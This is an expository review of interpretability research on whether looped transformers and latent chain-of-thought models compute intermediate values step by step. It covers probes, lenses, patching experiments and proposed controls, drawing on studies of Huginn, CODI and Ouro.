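A standard transformer runs each layer once, but a looped model runs the same block of layers several times in one forward pass. If f is the block and x₀ is the encoded input, then

xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁), for t = 1, …, T

and the model predicts the next token from x_T. Four layers run eight times give the serial depth of 32 layers with the parameters of four, so extra loops leave room for more steps without making the model larger.

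Looping may also help a model chain facts. In the small 8-layer model of *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, the upper layers couldn't look up facts that only the lower layers had learned. A looped model returns to the same layers, so it could find a bridge entity in one loop and look up the next fact in the following one. Saunshi and colleagues (2025) proved that one loop can do the work of one written reasoning step. But Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inside the Loop* that this proof doesn't show that trained models use their loops this way. If they do, each intermediate value should become readable about one loop before the next.

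### A general-purpose looped model

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for this order in Huginn-3.5B, a general-purpose looped model from 2025. Huginn has two opening layers, four layers that it repeats in a loop, and two closing layers called the coda. With 16 loops, it runs 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 layers, which Lu and colleagues call blocks. The repeated layers also receive the encoded question again at the start of every loop.

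They asked Huginn for direct answers to 2,000 problems with three single-digit numbers, such as (9 + 8) × 2, and it got 19% right. They then read the last token with the logit lens and the coda lens. The coda lens runs a state through the two closing layers before applying the output step.

The logit lens and the coda lens disagreed sharply. After the fourth layer of the repeated block, the logit lens gave unrelated words such as "friendships", while the coda lens gave digits for the same state. After the block's first layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits and the coda lens gave words such as "answer". The rank of the model's final answer therefore rose and fell within every loop, which makes an onset layer almost meaningless, so Lu and colleagues compared values only once per loop, after the layer where each lens worked best.

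Lu and colleagues tested the order on the 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final values were different single digits. In 2 × 3 + 1, for example, the 6 should become readable before the 7. Instead, both values quickly became more readable in the first few loops, with the final value ahead. Around loop 6, their order reversed in most questions. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model might be re-evaluating the answer there, but they did not test this. Extra loops helped little on GSM8K, where accuracy without written steps rose from 3.1% with four loops to 4.9% with 32. With written steps, Huginn scored 24.9%.

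The early ranks are weak evidence against stepwise computation. Every digit should rise in rank once a model predicts that the answer is a number, so the early rise of 6 and 7 may not mean that Huginn had computed either. The only baseline was the word "the", and an unrelated digit would have been better. The readings also come only from the last token, and Merin showed that readouts there can miss values that are present.

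A newer study, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026), suggests that one reading per loop is also too coarse. Wang and Reid fitted the Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues to different stages of Huginn's loops. For the prompt "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", they could read "Tokyo" by loop 2 or 3, and it stayed readable through loop 16. If Huginn computes "Japan" before "Tokyo", it must do so within those first loops. Answers to harder questions took more loops to settle.

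The remaining loops don't seem to extend the chain. Huginn's block receives the question again in every loop, and Wang and Reid replaced it with a question that differed by one word. The output switched to the new question's answer in all 30 variants of the test, even when the replacement began only at loop 12. Huginn thus keeps recomputing its answer from the question. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, report similar behaviour in many looped models, where each layer's output settles towards a fixed point and every loop repeats the same stages of processing.

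### Chains of up to 20 stored facts

Models trained specifically on chains of facts behave differently. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) invented 2,000 facts linking 200 entities through 10 relations. Each question gives a starting entity and a list of relations, and the model has to name the entity at the end. Training rewarded only this answer. The researchers started with single facts and two-hop questions, and added longer chains whenever the model answered 95% of questions at the current length correctly.

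Each model repeats a block of four layers. One model was trained with six loops every time and learned chains of up to 13 hops. Another was trained with a random number of loops, between two and eight, and learned chains of up to 22 hops.

Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, trained linear probes on these models at every loop, layer and token. The intermediate entities became readable in the order of the chain. This held for chains of 6 and 12 hops, and for the first ten entities of 20-hop chains in the six-loop model. The probes found each entity at the token of the relation that leads to it. Later entities therefore appear at later loops and later tokens, like the diagonal in Lin and colleagues' arithmetic models.

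The models completed more than one hop per loop. The six-loop model reached 80% accuracy at loop 4 on 6-hop chains and at loop 6 on 12-hop chains. The variable-loop model needed only two loops for the 6-hop chains and five for the 12-hop chains. Six loops of four layers make 24 layers, so the six-loop model used two layers per hop on the 12-hop chains.

Massoli and colleagues also changed the intermediate entities in ten-hop chains. For each loop, they first determined how far along the chain the probes could reliably read. At the start of loops 2, 3, 4 and 5, this was typically 1, 3, 5 and 8 entities. They then changed the last readable entity, using a donor question with a different starting entity but the same remaining relations:

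h′ = h + P(h_donor − h)

Here P keeps only the directions that the probes use to tell entities apart, so the rest of the state stays the same. The final answer changed to match the new entity in 79% to 97% of cases, compared with 10% to 21% for random replacements of the same size. One loop later, the next two entities in the chain had usually changed too, the third less often, and the fourth hardly ever. When the donor question led to the same entity by a different route, the answer stayed the same in more than 99.5% of cases.

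These results show that the intermediate entities appear in order and that the model uses them. The model forms an entity and looks up the next few from it within one loop, regardless of how it reached that entity. However, the patching covers only one trained model and only questions where the readable part of the chain had reached the typical length.

A lens can also easily miss a chain in the same model. Massoli and colleagues applied the model's own output step at the answer token after each loop, much as Lu and colleagues did with Huginn. The starting entity and all the bridge entities except the last ranked first in at most 6.7% of chains at any loop. A researcher who looked only at the top prediction at that token would have concluded that the model skips most of the chain.

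### Steps per loop

The number of loops before a value appears depends on training as well as on the number of steps. Massoli and colleagues showed this with single facts, such as the birth city of an invented person, which need no chain of steps. They trained models on 100,000 people and measured when a lens reached 95% of its final performance. This took 3.8 loops in models with four loops and 6.7 in models with eight. When they instead trained models to give the answer after every loop, with a separate readout for each, nearly all the information was available after the first loop. So a value that appears in a late loop doesn't show that the model needed many steps to compute it.

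Sesodia and colleagues found the same flexibility in chains. Their models received the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order and had to follow them for a given number of hops. On eight-hop questions, a model with 16 loops typically advanced about one node per loop and finished by loop 12, while a model with four loops followed several hops in each. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report that on a similar task, a model trained on problems with n positions and run for T loops learns to solve about n/T positions per loop. They also found that standard transformers learned to combine steps in parallel on this task, whereas looped ones worked through them in sequence.

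Sesodia and colleagues tested the effect of looping by comparing a four-layer block run eight times with a standard 32-layer model. The table shows the first layer at which a probe beat a control probe by at least 50 percentage points on four-hop questions. It covers three training runs of each model, all of which learned the task.

| Model | First node | Second node | Third node | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
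| Looped, run 1 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Looped, run 2 | 8 | 13 | 20 | 24 |
| Looped, run 3 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Standard, run 1 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Standard, run 2 | 17 | 25 | 29 | 30 |
| Standard, run 3 | 25 | 28 | 32 | 31 |

The nodes appear over several loops in the looped models, but nearly all of them appear in the last eight layers of the standard models. In the third standard run, the answer appears one layer before the node it should depend on. The probes read only the token just before the answer, so the standard models may follow the earlier links at other tokens. When Sesodia and colleagues also trained a standard model's intermediate layers to predict the output, its nodes spread out too, so the spread isn't unique to looping.

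Their patching results support the stepwise account less clearly than the table does. When they inserted a state from a question about the same cycle but with a different starting node, the model usually gave the other question's answer. They also inserted states from questions about a different cycle. If the model continues from the node it has reached, it should then follow the links in the question it was asked. It did so in at most 19% of cases in one of five runs, and at about the rate of guessing in the others. The inserted state may therefore already contain more than the current node.

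### Order over positions in CODI

CODI, a 2025 training method, adds computation differently. After reading the question, a CODI model takes the top-layer state at the last position, passes it through a small network and uses the result as the next position's input in place of a written token. It repeats this a fixed number of times, often six, before writing the answer.

Each added position requires a full pass through all the layers, so a result from the top layer can be fed back in at the bottom, as a written token is. If values appear in order across these positions, that order therefore resembles the order of written steps and doesn't show that values appear in order across layers.

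Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a 3-layer CODI model with six added positions on chains of multiplications and additions:

s₁ = x₁, sₜ = sₜ₋₁ · xₜ + 1 (modulo 50)

The same model also learned to write out every step, and training pushed its states just before the answer to be similar whether or not it wrote the steps.

A two-hop problem has one intermediate value, s₂, which Liang and Pan call a bridge state. The logit lens gave s₂ an average probability of 36% to 71% at the six added positions. Liang and Pan then inserted hidden states from a problem with a different s₂ but the same last input. The answer changed to match the new s₂ in 90% of cases when they did this at the marker before the added positions, and in 80% and 72% of cases at the first and second added positions. By the fifth, the rate was only 0.5%, although s₂ was still readable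 there. After the second layer, a probe could already find s₂ at the marker, so the model does the first step in its ordinary layers and uses the added positions mainly to hold the result.

In most training runs on three-hop problems, the first bridge state became readable early in the sequence of positions and the second near its end, but in some runs only the second became readable. With four or more hops, only the last one or two bridge states were readable, even on 31-hop problems with 20 added positions.

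The arithmetic helps explain why a partial path can be enough. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 reduces 50 possible values to five, which discards much of the information from earlier steps. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 lose information this way, so the answer to a long problem depends mostly on its last few steps. With a prime modulus such as 41, no multiplier loses information. Accuracy fell sharply in that case, and even the last bridge state was no longer readable in long chains.

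Results on maths word problems are more encouraging for larger models trained with CODI or Coconut, a related method. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) reports that a complete solution, in which every input to a step came before its result, could be read in 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems. However, *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) found intermediate values even more often in a model that uses fixed learned tokens at the added positions and passes no states forward. The match between each position and the corresponding step also weakened sharply for later steps in every model tested in that paper. Readable steps alone are therefore not evidence that a model carries its results from one added position to the next.

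### How training affects the order

| Model | Training | Order observed |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn-3.5B | General text | Final value ahead of the intermediate one, then a reversal |
| Looped fact models | Chains of facts, from short to long | Entities in chain order over loops and positions |
| 3-layer CODI model | The tested calculations, with and without written steps | In order over positions for two or three hops, then only the last values |

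The order is again clearest in models trained on the task itself, though this training can be long. Kohli and colleagues' variable-loop model needed more than 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four hops, then quickly extended the method to 19 hops.

Sesodia and colleagues suggest that it might also matter that Huginn was trained with a random number of loops, and that each training update took account of only the last eight. A random number of loops could favour early answers, because any loop might be the last. But Kohli and colleagues also varied the number of loops in one of their models, and its entities still appeared in order, so random loop counts alone can't explain why Huginn showed no such order.

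Huginn may be poor at chaining steps. When Wang and Reid asked it which currency "the boot-shaped country" used before 2002, Italy hardly ever became readable and the model wrongly answered with the euro. Because Huginn solved so few multi-step problems, its results are weak evidence of how a more capable general-purpose looped model would work.

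## What else could produce or hide the order?

When experimenters changed an intermediate entity in the looped models trained on chains of facts, the answer changed to match, so the order found there reflects how those models compute the answer. Many other experiments compared only the layers at which values became readable, so their results could have other explanations. Most of these explanations can be tested, because they predict different results when an experimenter changes the problem, the readout or the model's state.

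### The top layers hold the next token whatever the method

The top-layer state at the last position has to encode the next token, whether the model calculated it, recalled it or guessed it, so a direct answer is always readable there. An intermediate value doesn't have to be readable at any particular layer, and if the model happens to represent it in a lower layer, it will usually become readable before the answer. Suppose the answer becomes readable at layer 24 of 28, and a value that the answer doesn't depend on is equally likely to become readable at any layer. That value then comes before the answer in 23 of 28 cases, or 82%.

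One control is to keep the facts and change the question. If the pens problem ends with "How many pens did Sara have at first?", the answer becomes 12. If this 12 appears at layer 24, the same layer as the 7 in the original problem, then the answer probably appears late because it is the next token. The gap between 12 and 7 in the original problem would then be weak evidence of an extra step. Similarly, in the smaller models in the study of family stories, the correct relation appeared at the same layer for short and long stories.

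The next token is also sometimes formatting rather than the answer. Curth and colleagues found that the probability of family words dipped in the final layers of almost all their models. In Phi-4-Reasoning, accuracy on ten-hop stories reached 50% at intermediate layers and fell to 10% at the top, where the most probable token was often a blank to fill in. If an experimenter locates the answer by the layer where its probability peaks, formatting like this makes it appear earlier, closer to the intermediate value.

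### General concepts before particular words

Models may also go through the same broad stages on any text. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, and the models still kept 72–95% of their original accuracy. They propose four stages based on this and other measurements. The first layers join neighbouring tokens into words and names. The next layers build increasingly abstract features, which probes can read, but make little progress towards predicting the next token. From about the middle, the model turns these features into predictions, and the last layers suppress unsuitable candidates.

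An intermediate value such as a country or a running total resembles the features of the second stage, while the answer belongs to the third. The stages alone could therefore make the country appear in an earlier layer than the capital. Lad and colleagues measured the stages on a million tokens of random text, most of which presumably required no chain of steps. They call the stages a hypothesis with fuzzy boundaries, and their averages may hide what happens at particular kinds of token.

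In the swapping experiment, swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, so Lad and colleagues infer that some of the layers' operations work in either order. Dependent steps have to run in sequence, because a model can't look up a performer's spouse before it has found the performer. Swapping layers while a model answers one-hop and two-hop questions could therefore be a useful control, since the swaps should harm two-hop answers more than the failures on the separate hops would predict. Swapping neighbours moves a step by only one layer, though, so a larger rearrangement might be necessary.

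Some words also tend to rank high in earlier layers than others. Gupta and colleagues found that the first layer's top candidate in Pythia 6.9B was gone by the last layer about 80% of the time when it was one of the ten most common tokens, and nearly always when it was a rare one. In tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as A to D, the permitted options rose to the top in the first half of the model, and the model chose between them later. When classifying texts as positive or negative, the model favoured "positive" on average until the last layer.

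They confirmed these two phases by patching. When they inserted a state from a positive-or-negative question into a multiple-choice question at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter. When they inserted it at a middle or later layer, the model answered "positive" or "negative". In a number problem, 12 and 7 could likewise both rise as permitted answers before the model has calculated either, and the more common number might rise first.

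A readout may favour one number over another regardless of their roles in the calculation. Using each number as the intermediate value in one problem and the final value in another controls for this. In 3 × 4 − 5 = 7, the intermediate value is 12 and the final value is 7. In 3 + 4 + 5 = 12, these roles are swapped if the model adds from left to right. A readout that favours 12 will put it first in both problems, whereas stepwise computation should put 12 first in the first problem and 7 first in the second. A third number that plays no part in either problem provides a baseline for how far any number rises in the readout.

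### Values that predict each other

When an intermediate value and an answer overlap, a probe for one is partly a probe for the other. The clearest case is "Paris" and "paris" in the subtask experiments, which are the same word. Two numbers can also coincide, since neighbouring values drawn independently from 0 to 19 are equal in 5% of problems. Problems with either kind of overlap are easy to remove.

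Cases where the answer and an input together determine the intermediate value are harder to deal with. For these, Merin used pairs of problems with equal answers, such as 2 + 3 and 1 + 4, where the second number is an unwritten intermediate value. The answer is 5 in both, so the model's representation of the answer alone can't distinguish the 3 from the 4. The pairs can also be used to test whether the model uses the intermediate value. If it does, patching the 4 into the first problem should produce 2 + 4 = 6, which is not the answer to either problem.

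### A probe that does the sum

Experimenters often take accuracy above guessing as a sign that the model has computed a value. In Yu's chains of additions, a copy of one input is enough to beat guessing. Let two neighbouring values x and y be independent draws from 0 to 19, and let the number added be their difference, d = y − x. Of the 400 equally likely pairs, 20 − |d| have a given difference, and y is different in each of them. Someone who knows only d can therefore guess y with a probability of 1 / (20 − |d|). Averaged over all 39 possible differences, this gives

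P(correct) = Σ [(20 − |d|) / 400] × [1 / (20 − |d|)] = 39/400 = 9.75%

Without d, the best guess is right 5% of the time. For a chain of n values, copies of all n − 1 differences together allow an accuracy of up to 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 14.3% for three values and 22.6% for five. If the state also holds a copy of the starting value, the probe can calculate every value in the chain by adding up the inputs.

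Using a linear probe, the usual precaution, doesn't prevent this. Suppose a state stores two numbers u and v as quantities. A linear probe can give each candidate s the score

score(s) = 2s(u + v) − s²

A linear probe can add two numbers, u and v, that the model itself has not added. Suppose the probe gives each candidate sum s the score 2s(u + v) − s². For a fixed s, this is a weighted sum of u and v plus an offset, and the score is highest at s = u + v. With u = 8 and v = −5, the candidates 2, 3 and 4 score 8, 9 and 8, so the probe picks 3. If the 8 and the −5 reach the last token by layer 10 and the next number by layer 14, such a probe would read the first result at layer 10 and the second at layer 14. Its curves across layers would look like a stepwise calculation even if the model had added nothing.

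The last token holds traces of much of the question. Merin took maths problems, added an irrelevant sentence about benches in a nearby park, and varied the number of benches or their colour. In Ouro-1.4B, a probe that compared otherwise identical prompts could read the number at the last token 96–100% of the time and the colour 99–100% of the time.

To test for copies, Merin trains the same probe a second time on a code that contains only the inputs, with a separate slot for every possible digit, and nothing computed from them. The second probe's accuracy is the "copy ceiling", and only the first probe's accuracy above that ceiling counts. Merin also asks for the remainder after division by 5 or 10 instead of the full sum. Remainders jump back to 0, so a linear probe can't get them just by adding the inputs.

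### Mixtures, operations and use

Exceeding the copy ceiling shows that the model has combined the inputs, but not that it has done so correctly. When Merin gave Ouro-1.4B plain additions ("What is A plus B?"), a probe could read the sum before the answer at 37 percentage points above its ceiling, and the difference A − B, which the model wasn't asked for, at 46 points above. The state apparently held a general mixture of the two numbers from which a probe could extract many combinations.

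The next test therefore changes the operation and nothing else. One version of a story has a friend give Sara b stickers, and the other has the friend take b of them away. After removing what copies of the inputs and the answer can explain, Merin measures how much of the remaining variation in the states a + b and a − b each account for. D₊ is the lead of a + b in the first version, and D₋ is the lead of a − b in the second:

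I = (D₊ + D₋) / 2

A model that always favours sums raises D₊ and lowers D₋ by the same amount, so its preference cancels out. In Ouro, just before the last digit of the answer, a + b explained 0.6% of the remaining variation in the first version and a − b explained 0.4%. In the second version, a + b explained 0.1% and a − b explained 0.8%. This gives D₊ = 0.2, D₋ = 0.7 and I = 0.45 percentage points. The correct value explained 0.7% on average over the two versions, so I is about 0.64 of that (0.63 using the unrounded figures).

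The ratio of 0.63 is higher than any Merin got from mixtures without a computed value. Merin built 420 sets of artificial states from copies of the inputs and random combinations of them. The highest ratio among these was 0.19, so Merin set the threshold at 0.30, and another 420 sets all stayed below it. Ouro passes, but narrowly. The tens digit, which is already written, reveals the carry and borrow, and removing these shrinks the lead of a + b in the first version to 0.1 points.

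An earlier version of this test compared probe accuracies, and it failed when checked at a point where the model must already have computed the intermediate value, just before Qwen2.5-7B wrote it. Probes there could read even random functions of the two inputs 99–100% of the time, so accuracy could not show a clear lead for the correct operation. Shares of variation could still show one.

The last test checks whether the model uses the value. Merin takes the part of the state that encodes the candidate, removes everything it has in common with the code for a copied input, and swaps only what remains. In Qwen2.5-7B, swapping an intermediate value changed the model's next result in about 30% of pairs without this removal and about 2% with it, so most of the apparent effect had come from the copied number.

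On the question about the capital of a city's country, replacing the country's code at the city's token with another country's code changed the answer to that other country's capital in 79% of 1,038 pairs, while a random replacement did so in none. At the last token, where the country is readable but not used, the same swap had no effect. The country would still pass any test of layer order there, because it is readable long before the capital.

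In five small transformers that Merin trained from scratch, the swap also detected an unwritten value that the model used eight tokens later. In those models, the operation test was positive at every position where the value was readable, including positions where nothing used it. Passing the operation test therefore means that a value is present, and only the swap tests whether the model uses it.

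Removing the copied inputs can also hide a real effect if the model encodes a value in much the same directions as the inputs. In the small transformers, one form of this removal left only 26–44% of the value's encoding. The swap then detected the value in three of the five models and gave a false negative in another. This is one reason the small effect of a + b in Ouro doesn't settle whether the model uses it.

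### Values that a readout misses

The opposite error is to miss a value that the model computes. Merin's minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ in one digit, show that ordinary probes can easily miss even a digit copied from the question.

An ordinary probe did best at layer 28, the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, where it read the digit 52% of the time. At the other layers tested, the same kind of probe read the digit at most 29% of the time, although comparing minimal pairs revealed the digit at all of them. With a threshold of 50%, a researcher would have concluded that a number stated in the question first appears at layer 28. Any answer readable at layer 24 would then seem to appear before the number it depends on.

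The digit is hard to read because it changes the state very little. In Ouro-1.4B, the states for prompts that differed in one digit were spread only 5–7% as widely as those for different questions, and the differences between questions lay along the same directions. When Merin replaced the digit with a random word in a smaller Qwen model, the state changed more and an ordinary probe read the word 24–74% of the time. A value may therefore become readable at the layer where its signal grows, long after it first appears. In prompts that differ only in their numbers, such as plain additions, ordinary probes read both inputs almost perfectly, so the problem mainly affects varied text.

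A probe can also fail because it is built for the wrong number format. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) compared four kinds of probe on the same states. A linear probe did poorly, but a small neural network, a logistic probe and a "circular" probe, which arranges digits around a circle, predicted the model's results well in deeper layers. On the intermediate results of word problems, the better probes reached 80–90% accuracy. The logistic probe also relies on weighted sums, so the linear probe probably failed because of how it represented numbers, not because it was too simple.

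Given these cases, researchers should check that the readout can find something certainly present at the same place, such as a number from the question, before they report a value as missing. If it can't, its failure to find the intermediate value is only weak evidence that the value is absent.

### Values at other positions

A value may also be readable at a token that nobody examined. A probe applied only to the last token would work for the three-number sums of Mamidanna and colleagues but not for the question about a capital.

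Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, trained probes at every position and layer. They wanted to know whether models work out an answer while reading a problem or only while writing their reasoning, the "chain of thought". Their two-step problems look like this:

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?

For each position, layer and variable, Kudo and colleagues trained a linear probe on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 others that shared no equation with them. They counted a value as derived once a probe exceeded 90% accuracy. In Qwen2.5-7B, before the written reasoning began, the best probes were 50.5% accurate for B and 17.9% for A. During the reasoning, they reached 100% and 97.4%. Replacing states in the reasoning changed the final answer, but replacing states in the problem text had little effect on it. They found similar results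 in eight other models and conclude that models compute the values while writing.

They also asked for direct answers, which Qwen2.5-7B got right 77.8% of the time. Before the output, the probes recovered B with 69.1% accuracy and A with 40.8%. No probe passed 90% at any position, including those in the output. But that threshold is higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a probe that recovered exactly what the model was about to write would match the correct answer only 77.8% of the time.

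Merin repeated the test in the same model and got somewhat higher accuracies before the written reasoning, 64% for B and 32% for A. At the last token of the problem, the probe read the second number in B's equation 99.8% of the time but the first only 59%, although minimal pairs showed the first number there without error. The 90% rule would therefore count the first number as absent, even though it is printed in the problem.

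Several weaker tests suggested that the model had worked out B early. B's two inputs were combined well beyond the copy ceiling, and swapping B's code without removing copies moved later results. The stricter tests didn't confirm this. The operation test was inconclusive at every position. In a short written format ("b = 5, a = 6"), replacing the whole state at the end of B's equation changed the model's written B in 96% of pairs, but so did replacing only the copied last number. Replacing B's code without the copies changed the written B in 2% of pairs.

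For direct answers, Merin ran a test that doesn't depend on finding the right code. Five tokens lie between B's equation and the token just before the answer digit. Merin replaced the whole state at all five tokens, at every layer, with states from a problem that had the same answer but a different B. If one of these tokens carried B forward on its own, the answer should have changed to the value predicted by the new B. This happened in 0.2–0.3% of pairs, compared with 88–90% when Merin replaced the state at the input number's token.

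When both problems in a pair have the same answer, the test can't detect a finished answer being carried forward to later tokens, so Merin repeated it with pairs whose answers differed. The five tokens then produced the other problem's answer in about 8% of pairs. Most of this effect came from the equals sign, two tokens before the answer. A weak early answer at the equals sign, or inputs stored there for later use, could explain it.

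This agrees with the conclusion of Kudo and colleagues for B in direct answers, but their evidence couldn't have established it. A probe read B 58% of the time at the last token of the problem, where replacing the entire state did not change the answer. If the model computes B as a separate step, it probably does so near the answer digit in the last layers, since the input tokens affect the answer through layer 23 of 28. With written reasoning, Merin's tests could not show whether the model already holds B before it starts to write.

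### Facts that the model can retrieve twice

Looking everywhere for the first layer where a value appears still assumes that there is one such layer. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) tested this assumption for single facts in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For each model, the test used 2,000 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

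They first looked for the point at which the model no longer needs to process the name. To do this, they copied the state at the name from one layer into all the layers above it and checked whether the model still answered "German". On average, this worked from layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen.

They then searched for the necessary layers below that point. Some layers received the state for Merkel, while the skipped ones received states for another person, such as Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. A set of layers counted as a path if the model still answered "German" and no layer in the set could be left out. Counting the input layer, the paths averaged 5.9 layers in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen. In Qwen, 79% of the paths skipped at least one layer.

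When Hochman and colleagues continued the search to the top of the model, they found a different path for about 80% of facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen. These paths ended much later, on average at layer 13.9 in Llama and layer 18.1 in Qwen. The same fact can therefore become available at very different depths. If a model found a bridge entity at layer 5 and again at layer 14, a readout that missed the first occurrence could place the entity after an answer the model had already derived from it.

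Redundancy also complicates patching. If an experimenter removes the bridge entity at layer 5 and the model retrieves it again at layer 14, the answer may not change even though the model normally relies on the early lookup. The estimated depth also depends on the method. When the skipped layers received a repeated state for Merkel instead of one for another person, the alternative paths in Llama ended at layer 17.7 rather than 13.9, but their length hardly changed. Hochman and colleagues suspect that conflicting information forces the model to retrieve the fact earlier.

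It is unknown whether models use the later paths in normal runs. Hochman and colleagues point out that these paths might be leftovers from training that become active only when someone disturbs the model. They studied one-hop facts, so their results show that repeated retrieval is possible, but not that it scrambles the order in longer chains.

A model may hold several copies of the same value. To account for this, an experimenter can replace the value at every position that might hold it, from a chosen layer upwards, and repeat the test with higher starting layers. Once the replacement stops affecting the answer, the model has finished using the value at those positions, however many times it retrieved it. If this happens at a lower layer for the first bridge entity than for the second, the order doesn't depend on which copy a readout found.

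### Comparing needed and unneeded values

Late output, processing stages, common words and copied inputs would all make many values appear in earlier layers than the answer, including values that the answer doesn't need. In stepwise computation, the needed values come first because the model uses them to compute the answer. A control can therefore compare a needed intermediate value with one that is equally hard to compute but irrelevant to the question.

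Existing experiments contain such values. In the sticker problems that Merin gave to Ouro, the answer is a + b − c, so the sum a + c is useless. Yet a + c reached 46 points above its copy ceiling after the second of four loops, then fell to 9 points by the last. The useful sum a + b peaked at 45 points after the third loop and fell to 22 by the last. The answer was still becoming more readable after the second loop, so anyone who had mistaken a + c for the intermediate value would have found it peaking before the answer, as stepwise computation predicts.

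Kudo and colleagues included problems with an equation that isn't needed for the answer, such as "C = 4 + 5" in "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5; A = ?". B and C each take one addition or subtraction of two digits. The table gives the best probe accuracy for each before the model starts writing its reasoning.

| Model | Needed value (B), % | Unneeded value (C), % |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | 43.7 |
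| Qwen2.5-14B | 44.3 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.8 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.6 | 47.8 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 43.5 | 36.7 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 40.8 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.2 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.1 | 18.3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 29.9 | 22.0 |

Before the reasoning, the needed value B was only 4 points more readable than C in Qwen2.5-7B, although Kudo and colleagues take the low accuracy for C as a sign that the model may not derive values it doesn't need. B reached 100% later because the model wrote it down. The gap averages about 7 points across the nine models. B also comes earlier in the text, so its probes had more positions at which to succeed, which could account for part of the gap. Most of what the probes detect in the Qwen models before the reasoning is therefore not specific to the needed value.

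These figures don't compare layers, and they come from models that were about to write out their reasoning rather than answer directly. A test of direct answers could add a second person to the pens problem. Sara has 3 boxes of 4 pens, Tom has 2 boxes of 9 pencils, and each gives 5 away. If the question is about Sara, the model needs 12 but not 18, and a question about Tom reverses this. Half the problems should mention Tom first, so that the order of mention doesn't favor either value.

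The position of the question matters too. If it comes last, the states in the story can't depend on it, and the two products must look the same there whichever one the model will need. The experimenter should then read only the tokens after the question, or put the question before the story. The result is a difference between two shares of prompts:

advantage = share with the needed value before the answer − share with the unneeded value before the answer

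If these shares are 80% and 77%, the order is almost no evidence of how the model reached its answer, whereas 80% and 30% would show that the model at least treats the needed value differently. The same comparison works for facts. Answering a question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" requires knowing the performer but not the record label. If the lower layers recall whatever is related to the song, as Liu and colleagues suggest, both the performer and the label should appear early.

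An advantage of zero would not refute stepwise computation, because a model might compute both products while reading and then use only one. The timing within individual problems is therefore also worth examining. If the model uses the 12 to compute the 7, the 7 should tend to appear late when the 12 is unusually late, and delays in Tom's 18 should matter less. General difficulty could delay all three values, so this test also needs the comparison with the 18.

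The equations that Brauer and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3 would suit this test in a large model. One prompt sets a variable called bec to 50, defines cad as 2 × bec − 21, and asks for 2 × cad − 29. The intermediate value, cad, is 79, and the answer is 129. The prompt also defines variables that don't affect the answer, and some of these could be made as hard to calculate as cad for comparison. Patching cad from 79 to 80 inside the model should change the answer to 131, while adding 1 to an unneeded variable should leave it at 129.
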